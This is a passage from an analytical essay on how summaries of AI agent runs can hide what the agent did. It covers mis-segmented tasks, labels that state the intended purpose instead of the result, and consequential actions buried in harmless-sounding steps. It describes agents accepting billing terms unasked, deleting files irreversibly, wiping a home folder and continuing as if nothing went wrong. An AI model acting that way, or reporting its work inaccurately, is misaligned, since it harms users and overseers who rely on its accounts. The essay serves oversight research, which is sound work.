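- The log has 4,950 pairs in total, so E = 2,439 × 2,619 / 4,950 = 1,290.5.

The ARI is (2,439 − 1,290.5) / (2,529 − 1,290.5) = 0.93, although one of the three tasks has disappeared.

In a short log, the same kind of merge lowers the ARI much more. If a program puts all 12 events of the invoice run into one task, the ARI is 0. If it keeps the clean-up separate but splits the email task in two, the ARI is 0.44. The penalty for losing three events depends on how much other work surrounds them, regardless of whether one of them deleted something.

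This happened in Jiang and colleagues' results. For seven tasks split into three pieces each, the ARI rounded to 1.000 in all three logs, but the number of tasks was wrong by one in two of them.

Counting tasks catches some losses that the ARI misses, but a lost task and an invented one cancel out in the count. In the three logs with eight tasks split into two pieces each, the system found the right number of tasks every time, but the average ARI was 0.920. Across all 126 logs, the count was off by an average of 0.48. Every wrong count is off by at least one, so the count was wrong in at most 48% of the logs.

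### What went wrong in the test

Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 points where the system had decided how to divide work among tasks, and checked the task labels by hand.

| Result | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or unrelated to a failure | 871 | 87.1% |
| Part of a task treated as a separate task | 68 | 6.8% |
| Recording tool's own operations treated as a task | 25 | 2.5% |
| Tasks confused because they shared a workspace | 24 | 2.4% |
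| Other | 12 | 1.2% |

These counts add up to 1,000, and the percentages match that total. But according to the text, the sample contained 1,107 labels, because some points had more than one. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 107. If they were all correct, the error rates would be slightly lower (6.1% instead of 6.8% for the most common error).

That error splits one task instead of merging two. A different recorder would probably eliminate the errors from the recording tool. Shared workspaces are more relevant to interleaving. For instance, two data analysis tasks may edit the same notebook, so the application and even the file give few clues about which task an activity belongs to. The invoice run has a similar overlap, because the agent saves the invoice in the folder it then cleans up.

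### Short detours

The test contains no short detours. Jiang and colleagues required every piece to have at least ten activities because they considered very short spans unrealistic. But the 61 episodes of task switching they identified in the original recordings had a median length of only five semantic actions.

The two figures use different units, but each activity contains one or more semantic actions, so ten activities contain at least ten semantic actions and probably more. The shortest piece in the test was therefore at least twice as long as the median switching episode in the recordings.

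The comparison assumes that an episode covers the whole detour. Jiang and colleagues define episodes as spans of semantic actions that show the behaviour, but such a span could include only the actions around the switch. In that case, the detours might have been longer than five semantic actions. The recordings also come from people working on one assigned task, so they may contain fewer or shorter detours than recordings of an ordinary day would.

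The high scores are good evidence that the system can reassemble substantial tasks from long pieces, even when the tasks share applications. They don't show that it would keep a three-event clean-up separate, and the rule about tiny tasks gives some reason to expect that it often wouldn't.

A separate test on the original recordings doesn't settle this either, because it checked only whether the system's list of tasks captured the assigned task. A system could pass while losing every detour. GPT-5.5 judged that the list captured the assigned task in 94.7% of sessions, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged that it did in 89.5%.

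Researchers could test how a system handles short detours by inserting one to five activities from another task into a long recording, then reporting how many of the inserted tasks got their own group. In the example with 60, 37 and 3 activities, the smallest task would score zero on this measure. The average over all three tasks would be 67%, which describes the loss better than an ARI of 0.93.

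### Showing tasks that stop and resume

Once a program has untangled the tasks, the display still has to show them. One option is to use parallel lanes, with a column for each task and time running down the page:

| Events | Invoice for Priya | Clean-up of Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Accept new billing terms and download the August invoice | |
| 6–8 | | Permanently delete twelve files |
| 9–12 | Resumed: email the August invoice | |

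Lanes show which actions belong to the same task and the order in which they happened, but they take up a lot of space. A log with 15 tasks would need 15 columns, and most of the cells would be empty. A single list in time order with "resumed" markers is more compact, though the reader has to assemble each task from separate lines.

A list organized by task is easier to follow, but it loses strict time order. For the invoice run, it would show the download and the email together, followed by the deletion, so a reader might conclude that the agent deleted the files after sending the message. This would matter if one of the twelve deleted files was a copy of the correct September invoice. A list in time order would show that the copy was already gone when the agent chose its attachment. Event numbers or times beside each line would preserve the order, but readers would have to compare them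 across tasks.

Designers sometimes give up time order for other reasons. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges an agent's research run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with a standard chat workspace. Both versions included the full transcript. The researchers reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took less effort to use. Atlas also offered several new ways to view the results, so the study doesn't show how much the tree contributed. Nor does it show whether anyone misjudged the order of events.

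Iyamu's program uses a simpler method for very short detours. If the user leaves an application or website and returns within 20 seconds, the program keeps the surrounding work as one stretch and lists the detour as an interruption, with the other application's name and the number of seconds. It doesn't count that time toward the main work. This keeps the list short without discarding the detour entirely. But deleting a folder can take much less than 20 seconds, and the entry might then read only "file manager, 12 seconds".

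## Labels that state the usual purpose instead of the actual one

A step with correct boundaries can still have the wrong label. In the invoice run, a program could group events 4 and 5 as the reference does but label them "Download the September invoice", although the agent downloaded August's.

A label can report four different things about a step:

| Content of the label | Event 5, the download | Event 3, the pop-up |
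|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Clicked a download link | Clicked "Accept" |
| What resulted | August's invoice arrived in the Downloads folder | New billing terms took effect |
| What the agent was trying to do | Get September's invoice | Reach the invoices page, probably |
| What such actions are usually for | Getting the invoice that the user asked for | Getting past a notice |

An action's usual purpose is a generalization about many runs, and a label misleads when it presents that generalization as a fact about one run. An agent that sets out to fetch September's invoice usually gets it, so "September" is a good guess at the result, but it is wrong for this run.

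The error is hard to notice because most labels are written as commands. "Download the September invoice" could mean that the agent tried to download it or that it succeeded. If the download failed, the label is still correct as a statement of the agent's aim, but many readers will take it as a result. The past-tense label "Downloaded the September invoice" would be plainly false.

### The same clicks can fit several purposes

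In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (2024), Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google tested how well people and models can work out a goal from a recording. They used recordings of people carrying out written goals on websites and Android phones, hid the goals, and asked two people and two models to write the most likely goal for each recording.

Two descriptions match if every reasonable way of completing either one also completes the other. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "Buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" match only partly, because a later ticket would satisfy the second but not the first. Annotators judged the matches by hand:

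| Comparison | Web recordings | Android recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A person and the original goal | 80% | 76% |
| The two people with each other | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original goal | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 and the original goal | 44% | 59% |

In one web recording, the user's goal was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the list had them, and it was also the cheapest. Nothing earlier in the recording suggested an interest in wheels, and price is a common reason for choosing a rental, so two careful annotators independently wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. Agreement between annotators therefore doesn't prove that a label gives the actual purpose.

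On Android, the two annotators agreed with each other much more often than with the original goal. Most of their disagreements with it involved goals the phone already met. If the goal was to turn on WiFi and WiFi was already on, for example, they wrote something like "Show WiFi settings". This counts as only a partial match, but it is the better label for someone who wants to know what happened, because nobody turned anything on.

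The test also excludes runs like the invoice example. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that each recording achieves its goal, and they rejected those that didn't before making the manual comparison. These rejections, along with those for faulty web screenshots, removed 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web ones. Readers can therefore infer little from the table's percentages about labels for unsuccessful work.

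### Why labelers choose the usual purpose

A labeler that has read the user's request can take a purpose for every step from it, but the request may not describe what happened. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to delete all emails from a certain sender when there are none. A label copied from that request would report a deletion that never took place. When people checked 100 requests against Android recordings, they changed about 30% of the requests, even though a model had already removed irrelevant remarks.

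A language model also tends to favor common descriptions over rare ones, because it produces text that is likely given its input. The resulting label can be wrong even when the model weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose that agents asked for September's invoice download the right file 95% of the time and August's the other 5%. The screenshot shows a blurred file name that is ten times as likely to appear if the file is August's. The odds of September to August start at 19 to 1 and fall to 19 to 10, which still gives September a probability of about 66%. A model that writes the likeliest label will write "September". That label will be right in most runs but wrong in those where the agent downloaded August's invoice, which are the runs a reader most needs to know about.

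Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output, can make this worse. Cohen and colleagues trained a model to turn descriptions of single actions into a statement of the user's goal. The goals in the training data often contained details that the descriptions lacked, so the model learned to invent details. If a description mentions only "an invoice" and the training goal is "Download the September invoice", the model learns to supply a month.

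Prompts can also require a purpose where the log shows none. Yan and colleagues' prompt for describing a single phone action requires a phrase beginning with "to" that gives the action's purpose, with no option to omit it. For a tap on "Accept", the obvious choice is "to continue". For the final label, Cohen and colleagues tell the model to give "the most plausible explanation for the user's actions" but also not to add new information. A model can't follow both instructions if the descriptions contain no evidence of a purpose. Berkovitch and colleagues tell their models to ignore pop-ups and default dialogs, which would exclude the billing terms from the start.

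People make similar mistakes when they remember stories. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) studied familiar routines, such as eating in a restaurant, which they call scripts. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves, readers assume that he ate it. Readers tended to confuse actions that a story had stated with actions that the routine only implied, especially after reading several related stories.

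Knowing a motive has a similar effect. In *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, Owens, Bower and Black (1979) told some readers what a character was worried about, such as an unwanted pregnancy. Those readers later misremembered many of the character's dull activities. A labeler that has read the request is in a similar position, although this analogy is not evidence about language models.

The parallel is limited. Bower and colleagues found that people remembered departures from a routine better than the routine itself when the departures affected the character's goal. Downloading the wrong month's invoice is such a departure. A person who noticed it would probably remember it, but a model that tends to produce common descriptions may leave it out.

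### How often labels are wrong

Berkovitch and colleagues checked whether the actions in each recording completed the task described in the model's label. On the web, 13% of Gemini's labels and 14% of GPT-4's described a task that had not been completed. On Android, the figures were 12% and 22%. All the labels that people wrote passed the check. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

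The models had particular trouble with phone settings. They often confused the order of the actions, so they were wrong about whether a setting ended up on or off. People made no such mistakes when the original goal was specific.

In the Act2Intention benchmark, Yan and colleagues compared each label with the intention that the phone's user had stated. They converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

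similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. The fine-tuned Qwen model grouped familiar users' actions perfectly, but its labels had an average similarity of only 0.49.

Yan and colleagues sampled 100 cases with correct boundaries and sorted the labels in the lowest-scoring quarter by hand into four categories: too general, missing details, worded differently but with the same meaning, and wrong in meaning. Most were too general or missing details. For instance, "Order a drink" would be too general for a user who wanted "a no-ice Starbucks Latte".

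This is fairly reassuring, because a vague label is usually less harmful than a false one. "Download an invoice" is at least true of the invoice run. But the researchers did not sort the other three-quarters of the sample, where a single wrong detail could easily go unnoticed. For example, "Download the September invoice" and "Download the August invoice" would probably have high similarity because they differ by one word.

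Participants stated their aims when they switched to an app, so the reference labels also describe aims rather than results. If someone opened an app to order coffee and gave up, the label could still be about ordering coffee, and a program that correctly reported the abandoned order would lose points.

Another result suggests that a model can learn typical purposes without learning what real people want. When trained only on invented users, Qwen grouped actions well, but its labels had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.49 when the training data included real users. Similarity fell as the training data moved from real logs to generated ones, even though the fully generated set was the largest. Some of the drop may occur because real participants phrase their intentions differently from a model.

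Task Model Induction's step descriptions were less accurate where people were correcting errors or exploring than in straightforward work. Jiang and colleagues also had the judge, GPT-5.5, check whether each description contained a step or detail that was absent from the log:

| Type of work | Descriptions with an invented detail |
|---|---|
| Straightforward work | 18.3% |
| Error correction | 35.7% |
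| Exploratory search | 31.5% |
| Task switching | 26.7% |
| Redundant repetition | 20.6% |
| Trial and error | 19.7% |
| Backtracking or revision | 12.1% |

Invented details were about twice as common in error correction as in straightforward work. One likely reason is that failed attempts depart from the usual course of a task, and a model biased toward that course describes the work as smoother than it was. But the figures cover every kind of invented detail, not just invented purposes. The low rate for backtracking may be due to chance, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 steps, four of which had invented details.

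The judge could be biased toward the expected purpose, as the labeler could, because Jiang and colleagues gave it the task instruction, which states what the person was supposed to do, as well as the activity trace. If an earlier stage had recorded August's invoice as September's in the trace, a description that repeated the mistake could pass both checks.

### Discarding the speculation

Cohen and colleagues found that models kept adding guesses about the user's intent when asked to describe single actions. When asked for shorter descriptions, the models left out important details, but full descriptions contained too much speculation. The researchers solved this by having the models put the speculation in a separate field, which they then deleted.

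In the first of the system's two stages, a small model receives a screenshot and an action, along with the actions immediately before and after. It lists the relevant details on the screen in one field, what the user did in a second, and any guess about why in a third, called "speculative intent". The program discards the third field and passes the other two to the second stage, where a fine-tuned model combines all the descriptions into one statement of the user's goal.

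For the download in the invoice run, the fields might contain:

- **Screen:** a list of invoices, with August's at the top
- **Action:** clicked the download link beside the first invoice
- **Speculative intent:** the user wants September's invoice

The second stage would receive "August" but not "September".

Cohen and colleagues also changed the training data for the second stage, using a large language model to remove any detail in the goals that did not appear in the descriptions. The fine-tuned model then had no examples from which to learn to add details.

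They tested these choices with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B on web recordings. To score the results, they split each goal into separate facts. Precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the original goal, and recall is the share of the original goal's facts that the model included.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Free-form descriptions instead of three fields | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.731 |
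| Training goals not trimmed | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| No fine-tuning in the second stage | 0.719 | 0.802 | 0.724 |

Precision was only 0.023 lower without the separate fields, and repeated scoring of the same output varied with a standard deviation of 0.016. The free-form version also removed the division between screen and action, so the comparison doesn't show how much discarding the speculation helped. The published first-stage prompt specifies a plain list and doesn't mention the three fields, which makes this part of the method hard to reproduce.

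Trimming the training goals had a larger effect. It raised precision from 0.756 to 0.814 but lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746, because some of the added details had been correct guesses. Any method that discourages guessing involves the same trade-off.

The remaining errors were more often omissions than hallucinations. Cohen and colleagues checked 20 examples by hand and found 14 omissions across the two stages and four hallucinations, such as a claim that the user had selected an item when they hadn't. In the full test, 8% of the facts in the final goals had no basis in the descriptions.

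With this method, the small model did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reasoned step by step about the whole recording and had a precision of 0.773. Both models are old, and a current one may need less help separating observation from speculation.

These scores don't show whether the method would correct the invoice label, because they measure how well each label matches the original goal. If the goal was to download September's invoice but the agent downloaded August's, "Download the September invoice" would still have perfect precision, and the accurate label, "Download the August invoice", would lose credit for the month. A fair test would need reference labels that describe the result, or a check against what changed on the computer.

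The final output is also still a guess, because the second stage infers a goal from the evidence left after the method removes earlier guesses. Someone checking an agent's work may find the action fields more useful than the final label.

### Withholding the request

MAP and Task Model Induction both withhold the user's request from their labelers, so the labelers can't copy it. Task Model Induction still usually identified the assigned task, so a labeler can often infer the overall purpose without seeing the request.

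But withholding the request from labelers doesn't stop them from assuming that an action had its usual purpose. The people who guessed that the user wanted the cheapest truck had not seen the request either. The log can also reveal parts of the request. If the agent in the invoice run wrote "Here is the September invoice" in the email, a labeler could take the month from there.

If a labeler never sees the request, its label also can't show that the result differs from it. Two passes could solve this. The first would describe the result without seeing the request, and the second would compare that description with the request and report any difference. The second pass shouldn't be able to edit the first description, or it might change "August" back to "September".

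### Allowing "unknown"

A labeler can leave out a detail when the evidence is weak. Suppose that a wrong detail costs w, a missing one costs u, and the detail is correct with probability p. Including it has the lower expected cost when:

p > 1 − u / w

If a wrong month is ten times as bad as a missing one, the labeler should name the month only if its probability is above 90%. In the example with the blurred file name, September had a probability of 66%, so the label should be "Download an invoice (month unclear)".

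The rule works only if the labeler takes the evidence into account. If it ignored the file name, it would still give September a 95% probability and include it in the label. An "unknown" option therefore helps only when the labeler recognizes that it is uncertain.

Yan and colleagues tested a similar option for predicting what a phone user would want to do next. A second model scored each prediction, and the system withheld those with low confidence. With a threshold of 0.60, it showed 40% of its predictions, and their average similarity to the user's real next intention rose from 0.31 to 0.39. At 0.80, it showed 14%, with a similarity of 0.44. Labeling past actions should be easier because the evidence is already in the log, but the test shows that a system may have to leave out a lot for a moderate gain.

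### Separating the result from the purpose

In Task Model Induction, the model writes the intended outcome of each activity in one field and the observed procedure and evidence in another. If a display shows only the first field, readers will see the intended outcome, even if the second field contains the correct result.

Building the outlines of goals and procedures separately also seems to help. When Jiang and colleagues had a model build both in a single pass, the rate of invented details in the procedures doubled. However, the single pass also produced fewer and broader steps, which could account for some of the increase.

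Assumptions can still get into the result field when it is separate from the purpose field. The same model may write both, and it can put "September" in one as easily as the other. Requiring the model to quote the visible file name beside the result would make such a mistake easier to catch.

### Showing alternatives

If the log supports several purposes, a summary could list them. For the truck, it might include "chose the cheapest truck" and "chose the only truck with 12-inch wheels". The reader may know which is right, especially if they made the request.

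Listing alternatives for every step would add a lot of text for little benefit, because most labels wouldn't need them. Berkovitch and colleagues compared the original goal with two people's descriptions and found that all three matched in 72% of the web recordings, and two of the three matched in another 24%.

Generating several labels with one model may not produce a correct one. If the model assigns a high probability to September, it may write "Download the September invoice", "Get September's bill" and "Save the September statement". Alternatives help only if they differ in something that matters to the reader, such as which file the agent downloaded.

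### Whether a label needs a purpose

A label that leaves out the purpose can be accurate but not very helpful. "Clicked a link, opened a folder, selected twelve items and pressed a key" leaves the reader to work out what the agent was doing, which a summary should explain. People rely on purposes to connect separate actions, and a researcher studying how people work may care more about their aims than about individual results.

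Inferring a purpose can also make descriptions more accurate. Knowing that someone is preparing a report, for instance, makes it easier to tell which changes to a document matter. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of their system that used only the order of the work, without the outline of goals. GPT-5.5 judged 63.2% of its step descriptions accurate, compared with 74.9% for the full system. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 76.6% and 87.8%.

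These are good reasons to include a purpose, but not to let it replace the result. For the invoice run, a summary could show both and give the source of each purpose:

| Events | What happened | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Signed in and accepted new billing terms | Reach the invoices (inferred) |
| 4–5 | Downloaded August's invoice | Get September's invoice (from the request) |
| 6–8 | Permanently deleted twelve files | Remove old installers (from the request) |
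| 9–12 | Sent August's invoice to Priya | Send September's invoice (from the request) |

The mismatch between August and September is now easy to see. The third row also shows that "old installers" comes from the request, so the reader knows to check what the twelve files were.

Separate columns for purpose and result take longer to read than one column, and in most steps they would nearly repeat each other. A summary could show only the result and add the purpose where it differs or where the result is hard to understand without it. If there is room for only one, someone checking an agent's work should get the result, since they usually know what they asked for.

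## Consequential actions inside harmless-sounding steps

A step can mislead even when its boundaries are right and its label is true. For example, the step "Sign in to the portal" matches the reference, and the agent did sign in, but the label doesn't mention that the agent also accepted new billing terms.

A step hides a consequential action when its label gives the reader no reason to think the action happened. Sending the invoice is also consequential, but readers can see it in the label "Email the invoice to Priya". The automatic summary therefore reveals only one of the run's three consequential actions.

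Restoring the missing boundary after event 5 would expose the deletion, because the clean-up would get its own label. But correcting the boundaries would not reveal the billing terms, because the reference also puts event 3 in the sign-in step. A reviewer who compared that step's boundaries with the reference and checked its label for false statements would find nothing wrong.

### Why summaries leave out the action that matters

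A short label has room for what most of the events did or for the goal they served. Accepting the terms was one of three events, and neither kind of label would mention it. A label based on the majority would be "Sign in to the portal", and one based on the likely goal would be "Open the invoices page".

Some summarizers are also instructed to report the most visible change instead of the most consequential one. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of how computer-use agents cope with common disruptions, includes a prompt for summarizing single actions with the instruction "Focus only on the most significant visual difference caused by the action." After a click on "Accept", the most visible difference is that the pop-up has gone, so the summary may leave out what the agent accepted.

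In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call the general problem "compression". A user gets a concise result after many steps, and the summary can hide where the decisive action occurred. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes a similar fault in agents, which may treat a "Confirm Delete" button exactly like "Next". A summarizer that skips confirmation clicks as routine would make the same mistake.

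*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, warns that users are more likely to miss hidden terms if the agent acting for them doesn't ask for their input. The user in the invoice run never saw the pop-up, so the summary may be their only chance to learn about the terms.

The agent's own messages often don't name the risk either. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on actions that were harmful because of a fact about someone, such as a pregnancy. In one set of tests across eight model settings, 83% to 100% of the runs with a harmful action had no message naming the risk. Counting any mention of the person's condition as a warning lowered the range to 61% to 91%.

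### How rare these actions are

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their coding sessions for command patterns that suggest an irreversible action. These included forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history, and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, each a request by the agent to do something like read a file or run a command. Only 1,148 of the calls (0.3%) matched, an average of about one for every five sessions.

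Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgments.

Both figures only approximate the number of consequential actions. A recursive delete may remove only temporary files, and a message sent to the wrong person matches no command pattern. Both samples also contain a lot of programming, so the rate could be much higher in office work.

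Even so, actions this rare barely affect an average score. Suppose one summarizer misses all 1,148 irreversible commands and describes everything else correctly. Another describes all the irreversible commands correctly but gets 1% of the other calls wrong, mostly file reads. The first scores 99.7% and the second 99.0%, although most people checking an agent's work would prefer the second.

### Weighting events by severity

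A severity-weighted score gives consequential events more influence:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of event i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary mentions that event and 0 otherwise. In the invoice run, suppose that accepting the terms, deleting the files and sending the message each weigh 20, and the other nine events each weigh 1. The total weight is then 69.

The table compares three summaries. The four-step version uses the reference boundaries and covers everything except the billing terms. The automatic summary omits events 3, 6, 7 and 8. The bare list names only the three consequential actions. The scores do not reflect the mistake about the month.

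| Summary | Equal weights | Weight of 20 | Consequential actions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 0.92 | 0.71 | 2 of 3 |
| Automatic summary | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1 of 3 |
| Bare list | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3 of 3 |

The bare list does best with a weight of 20, though it omits how the agent got the invoice. Below a weight of 9, the four-step version would do better, so the ranking depends on the weight chosen.

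A weight that works for a short log can also be far too small for a long one. If irreversible commands had a weight of 20 in the coding sessions, a summary that missed all of them would still score 94%. The weight would have to be about 309 to lower the score to 50%.

A simpler method is to report the share of consequential actions that a summary reveals, as in the last column, beside an ordinary score. This needs no numerical weight, but someone still has to decide which actions count as consequential.

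### Classifying consequences

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, worked with 12 experts to classify the effects of actions on a phone. Their classification has ten general categories and 35 specific ones, including effects on other people and whether the user can undo the action. Whether an action can be undone may depend on timing. Some apps let users withdraw a message only within two minutes, and an order is easy to cancel before it ships but harder afterward. Even a successful cancellation may leave a trace, such as a confirmation email.

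Annotators also rated the overall impact of each recorded task by how much control they would want. A task was minimal if they would let software do it unasked, moderate if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant if they would want to do it themselves. They rated 73% of the new recordings, which participants had made to show impactful actions, as moderate or significant, compared with 8% and 2% in samples from two existing datasets. A summarizer tested on recordings like those in the existing datasets could ignore consequences and still score almost as well.

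In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) rated 4,939 single actions on 193 websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Typing a review is rated SAFE, but posting it is rated HIGH. Accepting billing terms would presumably be HIGH, because the definition of that category includes significant actions with legal or financial risks.

Simpler schemes can miss some consequential actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) used four categories that people without a software background could understand: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Accepting new terms fits none of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes for a more specialized setting, and places regulatory filings above payments because they are irreversible and have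 legal effect.

Other researchers judge whole runs instead of single actions. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether web agents had performed "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects". With this wording, experts could leave out the acceptance of billing terms if the agent had to accept them to continue. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) also considered harmful side effects, but as part of deciding whether a run had succeeded.

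### How well models recognize consequences

Lù and colleagues asked language models the same question about side effects. The published results imply that experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. The two judges below received the text structure of the final web page.

| Judge | Runs with side effects found | Share of its flags that were right | Approximate number of flags |
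|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 of 72 | 7.7% | 857 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 72 | 14.0% | 179 |

GPT-4o found nearly all the runs with side effects, but it flagged more than three-quarters of all runs. Its flags were barely more accurate than random flags, which would be right 6.5% of the time. Claude raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the real cases.

Large general models also did poorly on single web actions. Zheng and colleagues found that these models recognized fewer than 60% of HIGH actions. A small model further trained on the dataset recognized 67% to 90%, depending on the test.

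These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better. The web-action test was also harder than summarizing in one respect, because the models had to predict an action's effect before it happened. A summarizer works afterward and may be able to see the result.

### Who decides what is serious

People don't always agree on what counts as serious. In the phone study, the first two annotators agreed on the overall impact level in 95.0% of cases, but they agreed on how easily someone could undo an action in only 55.5%. A weight based on reversibility could therefore vary a lot between annotators. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues also found that some annotators put an action in the same categories but disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant.

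Letting users set their own weights would account for these differences. A photographer, for example, may care more about deleted files than an accountant does. But the user isn't always the person affected. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel. Developers could reasonably publish default weights that users could raise freely but lower only for actions that affect nobody else.

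### The same click can have different effects

A button's name isn't enough to show how serious a click is. In a blog editor, "Save" may store a private draft or replace a page that the public can already read. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers safety checks for phone agents, gives the example of "Delete link", which only opens a confirmation dialog. But tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the item at once. A program that rated buttons by how alarming their names sound would probably flag "Delete link" instead of "Share".

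Models have sometimes overrated the impact of an action. Some rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH, though clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. In the phone study, a version of GPT-4 gave the highest impact rating to clearing a calculator history that was already empty.

A screenshot taken after the click often shows what the click did. If a dialog has opened, for example, the link still exists. But the screen after event 3 might show only the invoices page, so the summarizer would need the earlier screenshot to identify what the agent had accepted. Task Model Induction supplies both screenshots, while MAP supplies neither.

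Commands can be even harder to interpret. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is shorthand for that folder on the command line. The summary "Delete a stray file" would correctly describe the agent's aim but omit the loss of the user's documents.

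The agent's behavior after the command may not reveal a problem. In 68% of the reports where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Public reports come mainly from people who noticed a problem, so they can't show how common such accidents are.

### Giving each consequential event its own step

A rule could require the summarizer to give each consequential event its own step. The invoice run would then have seven steps: signing in, accepting the terms, downloading the invoice, selecting the files, deleting them, writing the message and sending it. If each label described its event, the reader would see that the terms were accepted and the files deleted.

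The rule adds three lines to the reference's four. In a typical coding session it would add very few, because irreversible commands are rare. But a developer who tuned the program to match the reference would have a reason not to use the rule, since the seven-step version has an exact F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the merge that hides the deletion.

The rule also separates actions from their preparation. "Delete twelve files" is harder to understand without the folder they came from, so the label should name the folder, or the display should keep the deletion and its preparation under one heading.

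### Naming the most serious event in the label

Another option is to keep the four steps and change their labels. For example, "Sign in to the portal" becomes "Sign in to the portal and accept new billing terms". This adds no lines and keeps the event in context.

Labeling a step by its most serious event works less well if the step contains several serious events. If an agent deletes a folder and pays a bill in the same step, a label that names only the worse one hides the other. The summarizing program would also have to rank the events by severity, which even people may not do consistently. It should instead name every event above a chosen level of severity, and split the step if the label becomes too long.

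"Accept new billing terms" is a better description of event 3 than "handle a notice", which hides the event's effect. Adding the new price would be better still if the pop-up showed it.

### Listing lasting changes separately

A summary could also list lasting changes apart from the steps. Grouping errors then couldn't hide them. Shi and DiFranzo argue that users need a clear account of consequential actions and of what they can still change, so the list could include both:

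| Lasting change | Event | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted new billing terms | 3 | Perhaps, by contacting the supplier |
| Saved August's invoice in Downloads | 5 | Yes |
| Permanently deleted twelve files | 8 | Only from a backup |
| Sent August's invoice to Priya | 12 | No, but the user can send a correction |

Zhong and colleagues built a similar system for files, called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes until the user approves them and shows both agent and user what each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, agents left the changes in place because the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without YoloFS, with less input from users.

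The test shows that the system can catch unexpected file changes, but not that people reading the final list would notice the bad ones. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't hold back a message or an agreement with a supplier.

A list built by a language model is less dependable than one built from recorded changes. If the model doesn't classify the billing terms as consequential, it will leave them out of the list, just as it would leave them out of a label or fail to give them their own step. The list may then do some harm, because readers will probably assume that a list headed "Lasting changes" is complete.

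### When there are too many flags

The main objection is that people stop reading warnings when there are too many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and likely to approve whatever comes next.

Studies of permission requests, which ask users to approve an action before an agent takes it, support the concern. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents rely so heavily on these requests that users may start ignoring them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as one way to oversee agents,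 but reports that checking each action is already proving difficult.

Usage data are harder to interpret. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying some attention.

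Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Ting Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the seven. Another group set rules in advance and received an average of 10.9 approval requests, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, most of them with someone's approval. The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the difference.

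A flag in a finished summary doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so it may be less tiring than a permission request. Flags could still lose their value if most are false alarms. Suppose that 0.3% of events are consequential, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary events. In 10,000 events, it would raise 27 correct flags and about 500 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.3% of ordinary events.

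False alarms are the larger problem in logs where consequential actions are rare. But some agents take consequential actions all day. If a customer service agent sends 200 replies, a separate warning for each would be useless. "Sent 200 replies to customers" is a better label, with separate lines for unusual actions, such as a refund or a message to the wrong customer.

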